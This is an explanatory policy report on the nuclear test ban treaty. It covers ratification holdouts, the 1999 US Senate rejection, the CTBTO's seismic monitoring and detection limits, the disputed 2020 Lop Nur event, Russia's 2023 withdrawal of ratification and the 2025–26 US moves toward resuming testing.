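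### The nine missing ratifications

Thirty-five of the 44 states have ratified. The others, as Lederer lists them, appear below with the reasons they have given.

| State | Status | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed 1996 | The Senate majority of 1999 doubted that warheads would stay reliable without tests and that cheating could be caught |
| China | Signed 1996 | Supports the treaty, but says its legislature is still considering it |
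| Russia | Signed 1996, ratified 2000, withdrew ratification 2023 | Wants the same status as the United States |
| Egypt | Signed 1996 | Wants Israel to join the NPT |
| Israel | Signed 1996 | Wants a finished inspection system, equal standing in its regional group and ratification by its neighbours |
| Iran | Signed 1996 | Objected in 1996 to weak disarmament terms, the use of national intelligence as evidence and Israel's place in its regional group |
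| India | Not signed | Calls the treaty discriminatory and wants a timetable for disarmament |
| Pakistan | Not signed | Said in 1996 that it would wait until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed |
| North Korea | Not signed | Says it needs nuclear weapons to deter the United States |

Several of these states are waiting for one another. American ratification would remove Russia's stated reason and put pressure on China, which many observers think is waiting for the United States. It would have much less effect on Egypt and Israel, or India and Pakistan, whose reasons concern their neighbours.

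### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it until the Senate had dealt with two other agreements he opposed, on missile defence and climate. In the summer of 1999 all 45 Democratic senators demanded action. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, surprised them at the end of September by offering a vote within two weeks. They accepted, although they did not have the votes to approve the treaty and treaties this important usually get months of hearings.

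The Democrats soon saw that they would lose. Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators from both parties signed a letter in favour of one. But the Senate had fixed the schedule by unanimous consent, and a few determined opponents refused to change it. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". The treaty was 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Four Republicans voted for it.

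Opponents argued that warheads contain thousands of parts and materials that age, and that nobody had yet shown that computers and laboratory work could replace tests forever. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the stockpile programme was going well but that they could not guarantee its success. Supporters replied that the weapons were sound, that the annual reports would reveal any problem and that the president could then withdraw from the treaty. Critics doubted that any president would want to face the political consequences of withdrawing.

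The two sides judged verification by different standards. Opponents pointed out that no network could detect every tiny explosion, so a zero-yield ban would bind honest states and leave others free to cheat. Clinton had already conceded in his message that there were "several conceivable CTBT evasion scenarios". He called the treaty "effectively verifiable" in the narrower sense that tests that escaped detection would be too small to undermine American deterrence. An opponent could accept all his facts and still object to making a promise that other states could break in small ways.

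The US National Academy of Sciences examined both arguments in 2002. Its panel found that the United States could keep its existing warheads safe and reliable without testing, as long as it paid for the necessary people and facilities, and that the tests most likely to escape detection would add little to the threat from an experienced nuclear power. A second study, in 2012, found that both the stockpile programme and the monitoring had improved more than the first panel had expected, but warned that these gains depended on continued funding. The technical case against the treaty is therefore weaker than it was in 1999, when the stockpile programme senators had to judge was only a few years old. The studies could not settle how much risk of small-scale cheating is acceptable.

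No president has asked for another Senate vote. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", then put his political effort into an arms reduction treaty with Russia. Donald Trump's first administration declined to resubmit the test ban but pledged not to test unless the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal required it. Joe Biden supported the test ban but did not press the Senate to approve it.

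### What a signature still requires

The Senate's vote did not cancel the American signature. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright assured other governments that the United States would continue to act as a signatory. The United States still has an interim duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It has never ratified that convention either, but its governments have generally treated the rule as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

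Lawyers can disagree about what the duty covers. On a narrow view, it forbids only acts that would make it pointless to carry out the treaty later. One explosion would not do that, since a state could test today and still stop when the treaty took effect. On a broader view, the purpose of a test ban is that nobody tests, so any test defeats it. The five nuclear powers took the broader view in a joint statement in September 2016, saying that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The Security Council took note of the statement in a resolution that month. The statement is strong evidence of how the five understood their duty twenty years after signing, but it is not a treaty, and any of them could now argue differently.

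Only a state that has ratified can argue that the long delay has ended its duty, whereas a state that has only signed stays bound until it makes clear it does not intend to join. Under a literal reading of this rule, Britain and France, which have ratified, could claim after thirty years to be freer than the United States and China, which have not. A court might well avoid this odd result by holding that a state that ratifies remains bound by its signature.

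Whether the United States has already made clear that it does not intend to join the treaty is also debatable. The Trump administration's decision not to seek ratification came close, but it was a policy for one administration and left the signature in place. The United States went much further with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, writing to the UN in 2002 that it did not intend to become a party. It has sent no such letter about the test ban, but a president could send one at any time, without the six months' notice that withdrawal would require if the treaty were in force.

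India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the treaty, so they have no obligations under it. Security Council resolutions separately forbid North Korea from testing nuclear weapons.

### Working without a treaty in force

The treaty provides for a permanent organisation in Vienna, with an executive council of 51 states. That council cannot exist until the treaty takes effect. In November 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission to build the monitoring network, write the manuals and complete the other preparations for that day. The commission has been doing this work for thirty years. It runs the network and shares the data with its members, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site, because only the council could approve an inspection.

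States that have ratified the treaty hold conferences under Article XIV, and foreign ministers meet in the years between, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. These meetings can do little more than appeal to the nine states whose ratification is still needed. The commission depends on its members continuing to fund it, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reported in August 2026 that funding problems were threatening its work.

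Austria anticipated this situation. In June 1995, and again the following February, it proposed that the states which had ratified should be able to meet after two years and agree to apply the treaty, or parts of it, provisionally. They could then have set up and funded the organisation without waiting for other states. Such arrangements can last for decades, as when governments applied the main world trade agreement provisionally from 1948 until the 1990s.

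The United States objected most strongly. It argued that provisional rules would lack full legal force, so inspectors would still need the consent of the state under suspicion, which was unlikely to give it. Other delegations asked whether the majority's decision would bind a state that had ratified but voted against provisional application. The conference left the idea out of the treaty, so the states concerned would now need a separate agreement to apply it provisionally.

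Such an agreement would be easiest to reach among countries that do not intend to test. They could offer one another inspections, and perhaps make the ban look more permanent, but the most important test sites are in Russia, China and the United States. Johnson, who favours the test ban and regrets the rule of 44, considers provisional application a last resort.

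## Could a secret test be detected?

The International Monitoring System, the network that the preparatory commission runs from Vienna, would almost certainly pick up a one-kiloton explosion set off in the ordinary way. Much smaller explosions may go unnoticed, or appear as a faint tremor that nobody can explain. The recent accusations of cheating all concern these smaller explosions.

### Four kinds of station

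The commission now uses the name of the body it is preparing, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). In February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) had 307 certified facilities in operation out of the 337 in the treaty's plan. The full network would have 16 laboratories and 321 stations of four types:

- Seismic (50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations). Seismometers record waves travelling through the ground. They are the main means of finding underground tests.
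- Hydroacoustic (11 stations). Underwater microphones, and seismometers on some islands, pick up explosions at sea. Sound carries so far in the ocean that 11 stations are enough.
- Infrasound (60 stations). Sensitive barometers record pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide (80 stations). Filters collect dust from the air, and some stations also measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test.

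Only the radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large conventional explosion shakes the ground in much the same way as a nuclear one. But a well-sealed underground test may leak nothing, and any escaping gas can take days or weeks to drift to a station. The network also depends on money from its members. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), a paper for a German foreign-policy institute, reports that the American contribution for 2026 was still unpaid in August.

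A seismic station has to pick out weak signals from constant background noise. The seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) explains the usual method in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. Software compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and reports a detection when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations are arrays of linked instruments. Combining 16 instruments can make a station up to four times as sensitive, though the gain is smaller in practice.

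Computers at the data centre in Vienna then look for a single place and time that would explain detections at several stations, and analysts check the results. According to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), the centre counts an event as valid only if at least three primary stations recorded it. This rule keeps false alarms out of the catalogue, but it also excludes some real events that only one or two stations recorded.

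### Explosion or earthquake?

An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, producing strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, producing stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. For larger events, they also compare the waves that pass through the Earth's interior with the slower ones that travel along its surface, since an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake of similar size. Several such methods depend on measuring magnitudes accurately, as the National Research Council noted in *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

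Depth and location also help analysts tell an earthquake from a test. A tremor that began 50 kilometres down was not a test, because nobody can place a bomb that deep. If a tremor began near an old test site, analysts can compare its signal with those of earlier explosions there. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waves were more like those of past earthquakes in the region than those of past tests.

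That event was large enough for many stations to record. Weak events are more difficult because noise hides part of the signal and mines and quarries also set off explosions. Kitov estimates that the data centre's catalogue for the region around Lop Nur is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

Analysts can detect weaker signals by searching for ones that resemble the recording of a known event. Kitov writes that this can lower the detection limit by a factor of ten. In principle, the method can detect a signal with a tenth of the noise's amplitude, though it works less well where natural tremors are common.

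### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its magnitude. The standard relation for hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so one kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45. Each tenfold change in yield moves the magnitude by 0.75, so a tenth of a kiloton, or 100 tons, gives 3.7. The same formula converts a magnitude back to a yield. A reading of 6.1 is 1.65 above 4.45, and dividing 1.65 by 0.75 gives 2.2. Ten to the power of 2.2 is about 160, so the yield was about 160 kilotons.

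By the same arithmetic, a magnitude reading that is 0.2 too high nearly doubles the estimated yield. The constants also vary from place to place. The figures above fit Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, where the rock carries seismic waves well. The rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of their energy, and the usual relation there is 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(yield). Evernden and Marsh (1987) described this "magnitude bias" when the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.1, and an analyst using the Nevada relation would have estimated its yield at about 470 kilotons.

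Seismologists are still adjusting the constants that relate seismic magnitude to explosive yield, even for Semipalatinsk, for which Russia published yields in the early 1990s. A conference paper, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), put the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion there at 4.55 instead of 4.45.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea has conducted the only nuclear tests since 1998, and the CTBTO detected all six. The table applies the hard-rock relation to the CTBTO's seismic magnitudes.

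| Test | Magnitude | Implied yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 |

The implied yields are plausible but rough. Nobody outside North Korea knows the true yields, so these estimates cannot confirm the formula. The formula may underestimate the yields because North Korea tested deep under a mountain, and deep burial tends to weaken the signal.

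Other institutions also measured slightly different magnitudes. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, put the 2006, 2013 and January 2016 tests at 4.2, 5.0 and 4.9 (NORSAR's *New nuclear test by North Korea*, 2016). Each is 0.1 higher than the CTBTO's figure, which raises the implied yield by about a third. The US Geological Survey measured the 2017 test at 6.3 (Phelan's *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*, 2026). That magnitude would imply a yield of about 290 kilotons instead of 160.

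One Norwegian station recorded all six North Korean nuclear tests from 7,360 kilometres away, with the seismic waves taking about 11 minutes to arrive, according to NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017).

The stations have also picked up much weaker events at the site. The automatic system missed a magnitude 2.1 aftershock two days after the September 2016 test, but researchers found it in recordings from one array in Russia and one in South Korea by using earlier signals as templates (*Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation*, 2016). By the hard-rock relation, an explosion of that magnitude would have yielded less than a ton.

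But detecting more small events gives analysts more to explain. Phelan reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 local earthquakes since North Korea began testing, far more than before. Analysts have to work out whether each suspicious tremor is an aftershock or a small new test.

### Small and muffled explosions

The Geneva experts of 1958 hoped to detect underground tests down to about five kilotons. The designers of the present network aimed for one kiloton, and the CTBTO (2026) says the network can detect tests of about 500 tons and above, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield.

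The detection limit is much lower at sites with a history of testing and good coverage. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2020 study by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Livermore weapons laboratory. They wrote that templates from past explosions may let the network detect new explosions at these sites of "a few tons of TNT yield or less". A state could test elsewhere to avoid this, but it would have to build a new site without satellites detecting it.

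A tester can also try decoupling, which means muffling the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The hot gas has room to expand and pushes on the walls less sharply, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. This method worried American negotiators in 1959. Both superpowers tried it, and Kitov writes that the Soviet Union once hid a decoupled explosion from seismic stations abroad.

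The National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence in 2012. According to Liang, the most effective muffling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In harder rock the expected factor is 20 to 40, which by the hard-rock relation would lower the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion from 4.45 to about 3.2–3.5. That is below the CTBTO's worldwide detection limit, but well above the best detection limits at known test sites.

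A country that tries to hide a test by muffling it in a chamber cannot be sure in advance how well the chamber will work, a problem the National Academies called a difficult technical challenge. Kitov adds that radioactive material may escape through cracks in hard rock, so a test that no seismograph recorded could still leave evidence in the air.

Tests small enough to hide could still be useful. The National Academies thought explosions under 100 tons could be used for safety tests and to develop simple low-yield fission weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state could work on improved designs and test some compact weapons. Earlier American studies had found that hidden tests would add little to the threat from an experienced nuclear power. This finding was more reassuring about Russia than about China, which has tested far less.

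### Why nobody can send inspectors

The treaty provides for on-site inspections of suspicious events. Any party could request one, using the network's data or its own intelligence, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. They would look for disturbed ground, measure radioactivity, set up instruments to detect aftershocks and, if necessary, drill. They would have to arrive quickly, because aftershocks die away and the gases that best indicate a nuclear explosion decay within weeks.

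None of this can happen until the treaty enters into force and the council exists. Until then, a government can invite foreigners to its test site, but no one can force it to. As Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in October 2026, the network may be unable to distinguish a faint nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. Governments can then accuse each other of testing, but they have no agreed way to settle the accusations.

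### The charge against Russia

Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of conducting tests with a very small nuclear yield. A State Department report on arms control compliance repeated the charge in April 2020. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, replied that his country had not deviated from its moratorium or its ratification of the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The Federation of American Scientists complained of "little evidence" in the title of its commentary on the full report, *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*.

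The first such report under President Biden, in 2021, kept the charge. It stated that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield" and did not meet the American zero-yield standard, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Two administrations had therefore made the accusation, although the 2021 report reaffirmed the earlier finding without presenting a new case. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, repeated that Russia had conducted "supercritical" tests, those with a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO.

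Seismology is little help here, because no foreign seismograph would record an experiment as small as those at Los Alamos during the first moratorium. The American case must therefore rest on other intelligence. The government has kept that intelligence secret, so outsiders can neither confirm the charge nor dismiss it.

### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

The US charge against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 (Michigan Public, 2026). He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang notes that the United States had never directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory before. In 2019 it had expressed only "concerns" about activity at Lop Nur, and its April 2025 compliance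 report did not mention Chinese testing, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

On 17 February, DiNanno's deputy Christopher Yeaw said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, Brumfiel reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw would not say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings. In Geneva six days later, he was slightly more cautious, calling it "a probable explosion", according to Newsday. He added that the signals pointed to a single blast and were not typical of mining.

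The CTBTO responded on the day of Yeaw's first talk that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 universal time. Both were far below 500 tons. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that "with this data alone" nobody could assess their cause with confidence.

NORSAR found a small signal at the same time and reached much the same conclusion, saying it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which fits an explosion. But small earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR could not determine the location precisely.

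Rombach finds the American case more persuasive. He thinks the double signal fits neither a natural earthquake nor ordinary mining, and suggests that an explosion caused the first event and the collapse of its underground chamber caused the second. Such a collapse can follow an explosion, but Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* points out that earthquakes alone can also produce pairs of jolts.

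The CTBTO's coordinates also weaken the collapse theory, because a chamber collapses where the bomb went off and the coordinates put the two events almost 60 kilometres apart. Location estimates for such weak events can be wrong by tens of kilometres, so both may have happened in one place, but the published positions are not evidence that they did. The two points are also too far apart to fit in a single inspection area, which the treaty limits to 50 kilometres across.

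### How large was it?

The hard-rock relation gives a yield of about 5 tons for a magnitude of 2.75. The State Department estimates 10 tons, according to Rombach, while Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel the yield might be tens of tons. These estimates are reasonably close for such a weak signal. They all assume the explosive was in close contact with the rock.

If China had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the State Department's estimate of 10 tons would imply a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. Dando thought the yield could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. Rombach argues that such a yield would be too large for the small experiments the treaty allows, and so strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. This argument is partly circular, because the yield was that large only if the explosion was muffled, and the main reason to suppose it was muffled is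 the belief that it was a secret nuclear test. Without muffling, a few tons of chemical explosive would have been enough to produce the signal.

Kitov looked for other evidence by searching the network's data from 21 to 23 June with templates from 76 earlier events. He found 30 small events across a wide region, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most occurred during working hours and in places with a record of activity, which suggests mining and other industry. He did not identify any of them as a nuclear test, though analysts had not yet reviewed the automatic results.

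The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, examined satellite images in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* and found nothing conclusive for or against the charge. A stronger tremor on the day of the alleged test, of about magnitude 4, was some 200 kilometres away and probably unrelated.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies China's nuclear weapons, told Brumfiel that recent images of Lop Nur showed more equipment and housing and at least one new tunnel. China also has a motive to test, since it is enlarging its arsenal with far less test data than the United States or Russia. But Rombach acknowledges similar construction at the American and Russian sites, and permitted experiments require tunnels just as tests do.

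The secret American evidence may be stronger. According to UNITED24 Media, The Washington Post reported on 9 March that US intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very small tests at Lop Nur in recent years. No other government had confirmed the allegation by mid-February, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

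China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had threatened the previous October. Jian Shen, China's ambassador in Geneva, said that China had never engaged in activities that violate the treaty. Rombach finds the denial unconvincing because China has offered no other explanation for the signal, and he says that continued silence would be strong grounds for concluding that it had tested. That goes too far, because a secretive government might refuse to explain an innocent event at a weapons site, and if the cause was a small earthquake, China may have nothing to explain.

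The public evidence therefore makes a small explosion plausible but does not establish one, and none of it shows that any explosion was nuclear. It also does not rule out a Chinese nuclear test, because a successful decoupled test would probably leave similar evidence.

### The Nevada experiment

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to learn more about such signals. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, said the experiment focused on detecting decoupled explosions "the United States determined that China conducted". It compared decoupling to the way a stealth aircraft looks smaller on radar.

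Scientists added tracer substances to the explosives and measured the effects with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers. They will use the data to check their models and refine the software that identifies explosions. Better models might help analysts interpret the 2020 recordings more confidently, but analysts would still lack recordings from nearby stations.

The United States announced the experiment and described it as non-nuclear. A foreign government with only a distant seismograph would have to trust that description, much as China asks others to trust its word about Lop Nur.

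### Visits and voluntary openness

Governments could reduce these doubts without waiting for the treaty. In October 2026 CNN reported that the United States and China had begun discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. China first raised the idea in meetings earlier that year, and the two sides discussed the American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). By October the Trump administration was pushing for the visits (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

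*媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a summary of the reports by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that Washington was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. Officials had talked mostly on the sidelines of meetings of the Security Council's five permanent members. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, did not discuss the visits when they met in September, and China still refuses talks that might limit its arsenal. The plan was therefore at an early stage, but China's proposal was notable because China and Russia had declined when the Biden administration invited observers from the other four powers to the Nevada site.

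Independent experts have suggested such measures for much longer. The Arms Control Association and others proposed in 2005 that nuclear powers adopt confidence-building measures at their test sites, but some governments called the idea premature. Rombach now proposes inspections by invitation, more sharing of data from monitoring stations, and advance notice of large underground civilian explosions. Advance notice would be the easiest for governments to accept, and it would explain some tremors that might otherwise look suspicious.

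Measuring equipment at a test site would be more useful than a short visit. Visitors see what the host shows them, and a tour of Lop Nur in 2027 could hardly establish what happened there in June 2020. Radiation detectors beside an experiment could help show whether its chain reaction sustained itself, which is the only way to address the charges about tests too small to shake the ground. The host would worry about revealing weapon designs, but American and Soviet scientists managed a similar problem in 1988, when they measured explosions at each other's sites.

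Permanent seismic stations close to the test sites would help identify explosions of a few tons, because several good recordings would show the location and type of wave much more clearly than one faint signal from Kazakhstan. Yeaw told the Geneva conference that China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near its Nevada site.

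## What did Russia's withdrawal of ratification change, and what could restart testing?

On 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament that he was suspending New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In the same speech he ordered the defence ministry and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, to get ready for nuclear tests. He said Russia would not test first, but would test if the United States did.

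He returned to the subject on 5 October at the Valdai Club, a yearly forum in Sochi. He said some specialists wanted to test new warheads to be sure they would work, but he was not ready to say whether that was necessary. He noted that the United States had signed the CTBT without ratifying it, while Russia had done both, and said the Duma, the lower house of parliament, could in theory withdraw Russia's ratification.

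The Duma passed the bill at first reading on 17 October by 412 votes to none and gave it final approval the next day by 415 to none. Its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said Russia would not tell Washington whether it meant to stay in the treaty. The upper house approved it on 25 October by 156 votes to none, the same day Russian forces rehearsed a retaliatory nuclear strike. Putin signed the law on 2 November.

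*Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten 2026), a brief for a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, reports that Russian officials justified the withdrawal as necessary to "maintain parity" with the United States. The two countries' positions had been unequal, but Russia had accepted that for 23 years, so the war in Ukraine explains the timing better. Rusten notes that some Russian commentators were calling for a test as a warning to the West, and withdrawing ratification was a warning with much milder consequences for Russia.

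### The legal effect

| Matter | Before November 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's ratification | In place since 2000 | Withdrawn |
| Annex 2 ratifications still missing | 8 | 9 |
| Russia's place at conferences of ratifying states | Full participant | Observer |
| Russia's signature | In place since 1996 | No change |
| Russia's monitoring stations | 32 facilities in the treaty's plan | No change |
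| Russia's declared halt | In place, on condition that the United States does not test | No change |

Russia also kept its vote in the preparatory commission, which is open to every state that has signed the treaty, and it still takes part in the commission's work. In November 2026 the commission rehearsed an on-site inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. Robert Floyd, the commission's head, told the newspaper Kommersant that Russians were among them.

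The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has no rule for withdrawing a ratification before a treaty takes effect, although it covers signing, ratifying and leaving a treaty in force. Governments have nevertheless done it. Italy ratified a United Nations agreement on high-seas fishing in March 1999, then withdrew its ratification so that it could join at the same time as the rest of the European Union. The usual justification is that the obligations a state accepts by ratifying have not yet begun. A critic could reply that the Convention requires a ratifying state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the interim, and does not list a change of mind as a way to end that duty.

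Either way, Russia's signature still carries a similar duty. By withdrawing its ratification, Russia may even have given up its best legal argument for testing, which was that the treaty's long delay had ended the duty. Putin also made it harder to claim that Russia no longer means to join when he said in November 2025 that Russia did not plan to depart from its obligations under the treaty, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.

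### "On an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025, shortly before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War, his name for the Pentagon, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". He cited other countries' testing programmes and said the process would begin immediately.

Putin had just announced tests of two new weapons, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Neither test involved a nuclear explosion. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Pentagon tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for explosive tests of warheads. Trump might have meant missile flights, subcritical experiments or nuclear explosions, and the United States was already conducting the first two.

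His officials gave different answers. Vice President JD Vance said that "sometimes you've got to test" an arsenal, and added that the American one was known to work. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said "resuming testing" was responsible. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said three days after the post that "these are not nuclear explosions". Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's choice to command American nuclear forces, told senators that neither China nor Russia had conducted a nuclear explosive test. Trump said in a television interview that both countries were testing secretly, deep underground.

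Putin responded on 5 November at a meeting of his security council. His defence minister, Andrei Belousov, recommended preparing for full-scale tests immediately. Putin instead told the ministries and intelligence services to gather more information and submit agreed proposals on whether to begin preparing. His spokesman repeated that Russia was keeping its moratorium and would test if the United States did.

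The United States also changed its position at the United Nations that autumn. Every year the General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the CTBT and the halt on testing. In 2025, 168 states voted for it, including Russia and China, and three abstained. The United States voted against it for the first time, and was the only state to do so. It said it was not pursuing ratification and was reviewing some of the policies the resolution mentioned.

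In February 2026 American officials clarified what Trump had meant by "equal basis". DiNanno, the State Department official who accused China, told the Conference on Disarmament that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria. His deputy, Yeaw, said on 17 February that the United States would return to testing, but not to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere. He said an equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard", and that China and Russia had set that standard. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, AFP, 2026) reports that he gave no date and left the decision to Trump.

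This reversed Wright's account, in which there would be no nuclear explosions, and left the size of any test open. The alleged Russian explosions were very small, while DiNanno accused China of preparing tests of hundreds of tons. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, found it "still unclear what size tests the United States would pursue". *Nuclear Testing Explained*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, reports that Wright continued to argue that experiments without a nuclear yield were enough, and suggests he may be right. In November, Croucher (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that a senior State Department official had not ruled out a full-scale underground test.

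### What each government now promises

| State | Current position | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Keeps its moratorium, but will take "adequate" action if the United States or other states test | A test by the United States or, on the widest wording, by anyone |
| United States | Will return to testing "on an equal basis", at a time the president chooses | Chinese and Russian tests, which it says have already taken place |
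| China | Keeps its moratorium and denies testing | It has stated no condition |

China's position is the least conditional. Its foreign ministry has also asked the United States to renew the five nuclear powers' commitment to a moratorium, as Liang reported. But China has never said how it would respond if the other two tested, and even an unconditional moratorium is a policy that its government could change.

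Russia's condition for resuming nuclear tests has widened since 2023. Putin at first named only the United States, then in November 2025 extended the condition to other states in the test ban treaty. A year later Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, spoke of "the United States or other states", according to Vesti. Read literally, this would mean that a test by North Korea, which is outside the treaty, could release Russia from its pledge. Ulyanov may not have intended the change, since he was speaking in an interview and said he was repeating Putin's position. But the wider wording gives Russia more possible reasons to resume testing.

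### How an unproven accusation can be enough

Each government judges for itself whether another has tested, and outsiders cannot check that judgement when the alleged explosion is very small or muffled. In such cases, a government that wants to resume testing needs only to believe, or claim to believe, that another has tested.

The United States used to refrain from testing even when another country's tests freed it to resume. The Soviet Union openly broke Eisenhower's condition in November 1958, and China broke Clinton's in October 1993. India's tests in 1998 lifted the ban that Congress had written into law. The evidence was beyond dispute in all three cases, yet the United States chose not to test. In 2026 the evidence is disputed, but American officials say it justifies testing. The wording of a condition evidently matters less than whether the government wants to be released from it.

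A single accusation could lead more than one country to resume testing. Suppose the United States sets off a 300-ton explosion in Nevada to match the test it believes China carried out in June 2020, based on a faint tremor recorded in Kazakhstan. It would be the first openly acknowledged test by any of the five powers since 1996. If the Chinese test never happened, the United States would have resumed testing because of a mistake. Russia could still test in response, because its condition for testing depends on whether the United States tests, not why. China would then be under pressure to follow.

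It is unclear whether a much smaller American test would meet Putin's condition. Vesti describes the condition as covering "full-scale" tests, and an experiment releasing the energy of a few pounds of explosive might not qualify. Russia could overlook such a test, or cite it as proof that the United States had broken its word. The Soviet pledge of 1959 was similarly ambiguous about French tests.

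Even non-nuclear work can raise suspicion. On 18 October 2023, hours after the Duma's final vote, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. It did so again in May 2024 and September 2026. Rusten reports that Russia was among those who questioned the first two experiments.

### Congress

No American law now forbids testing, so to stop a test Congress would have to pass a ban or refuse to fund it. Within days of Trump's post, Dina Titus, a Democrat who represents Las Vegas in the House, introduced a bill to do both. A standalone bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

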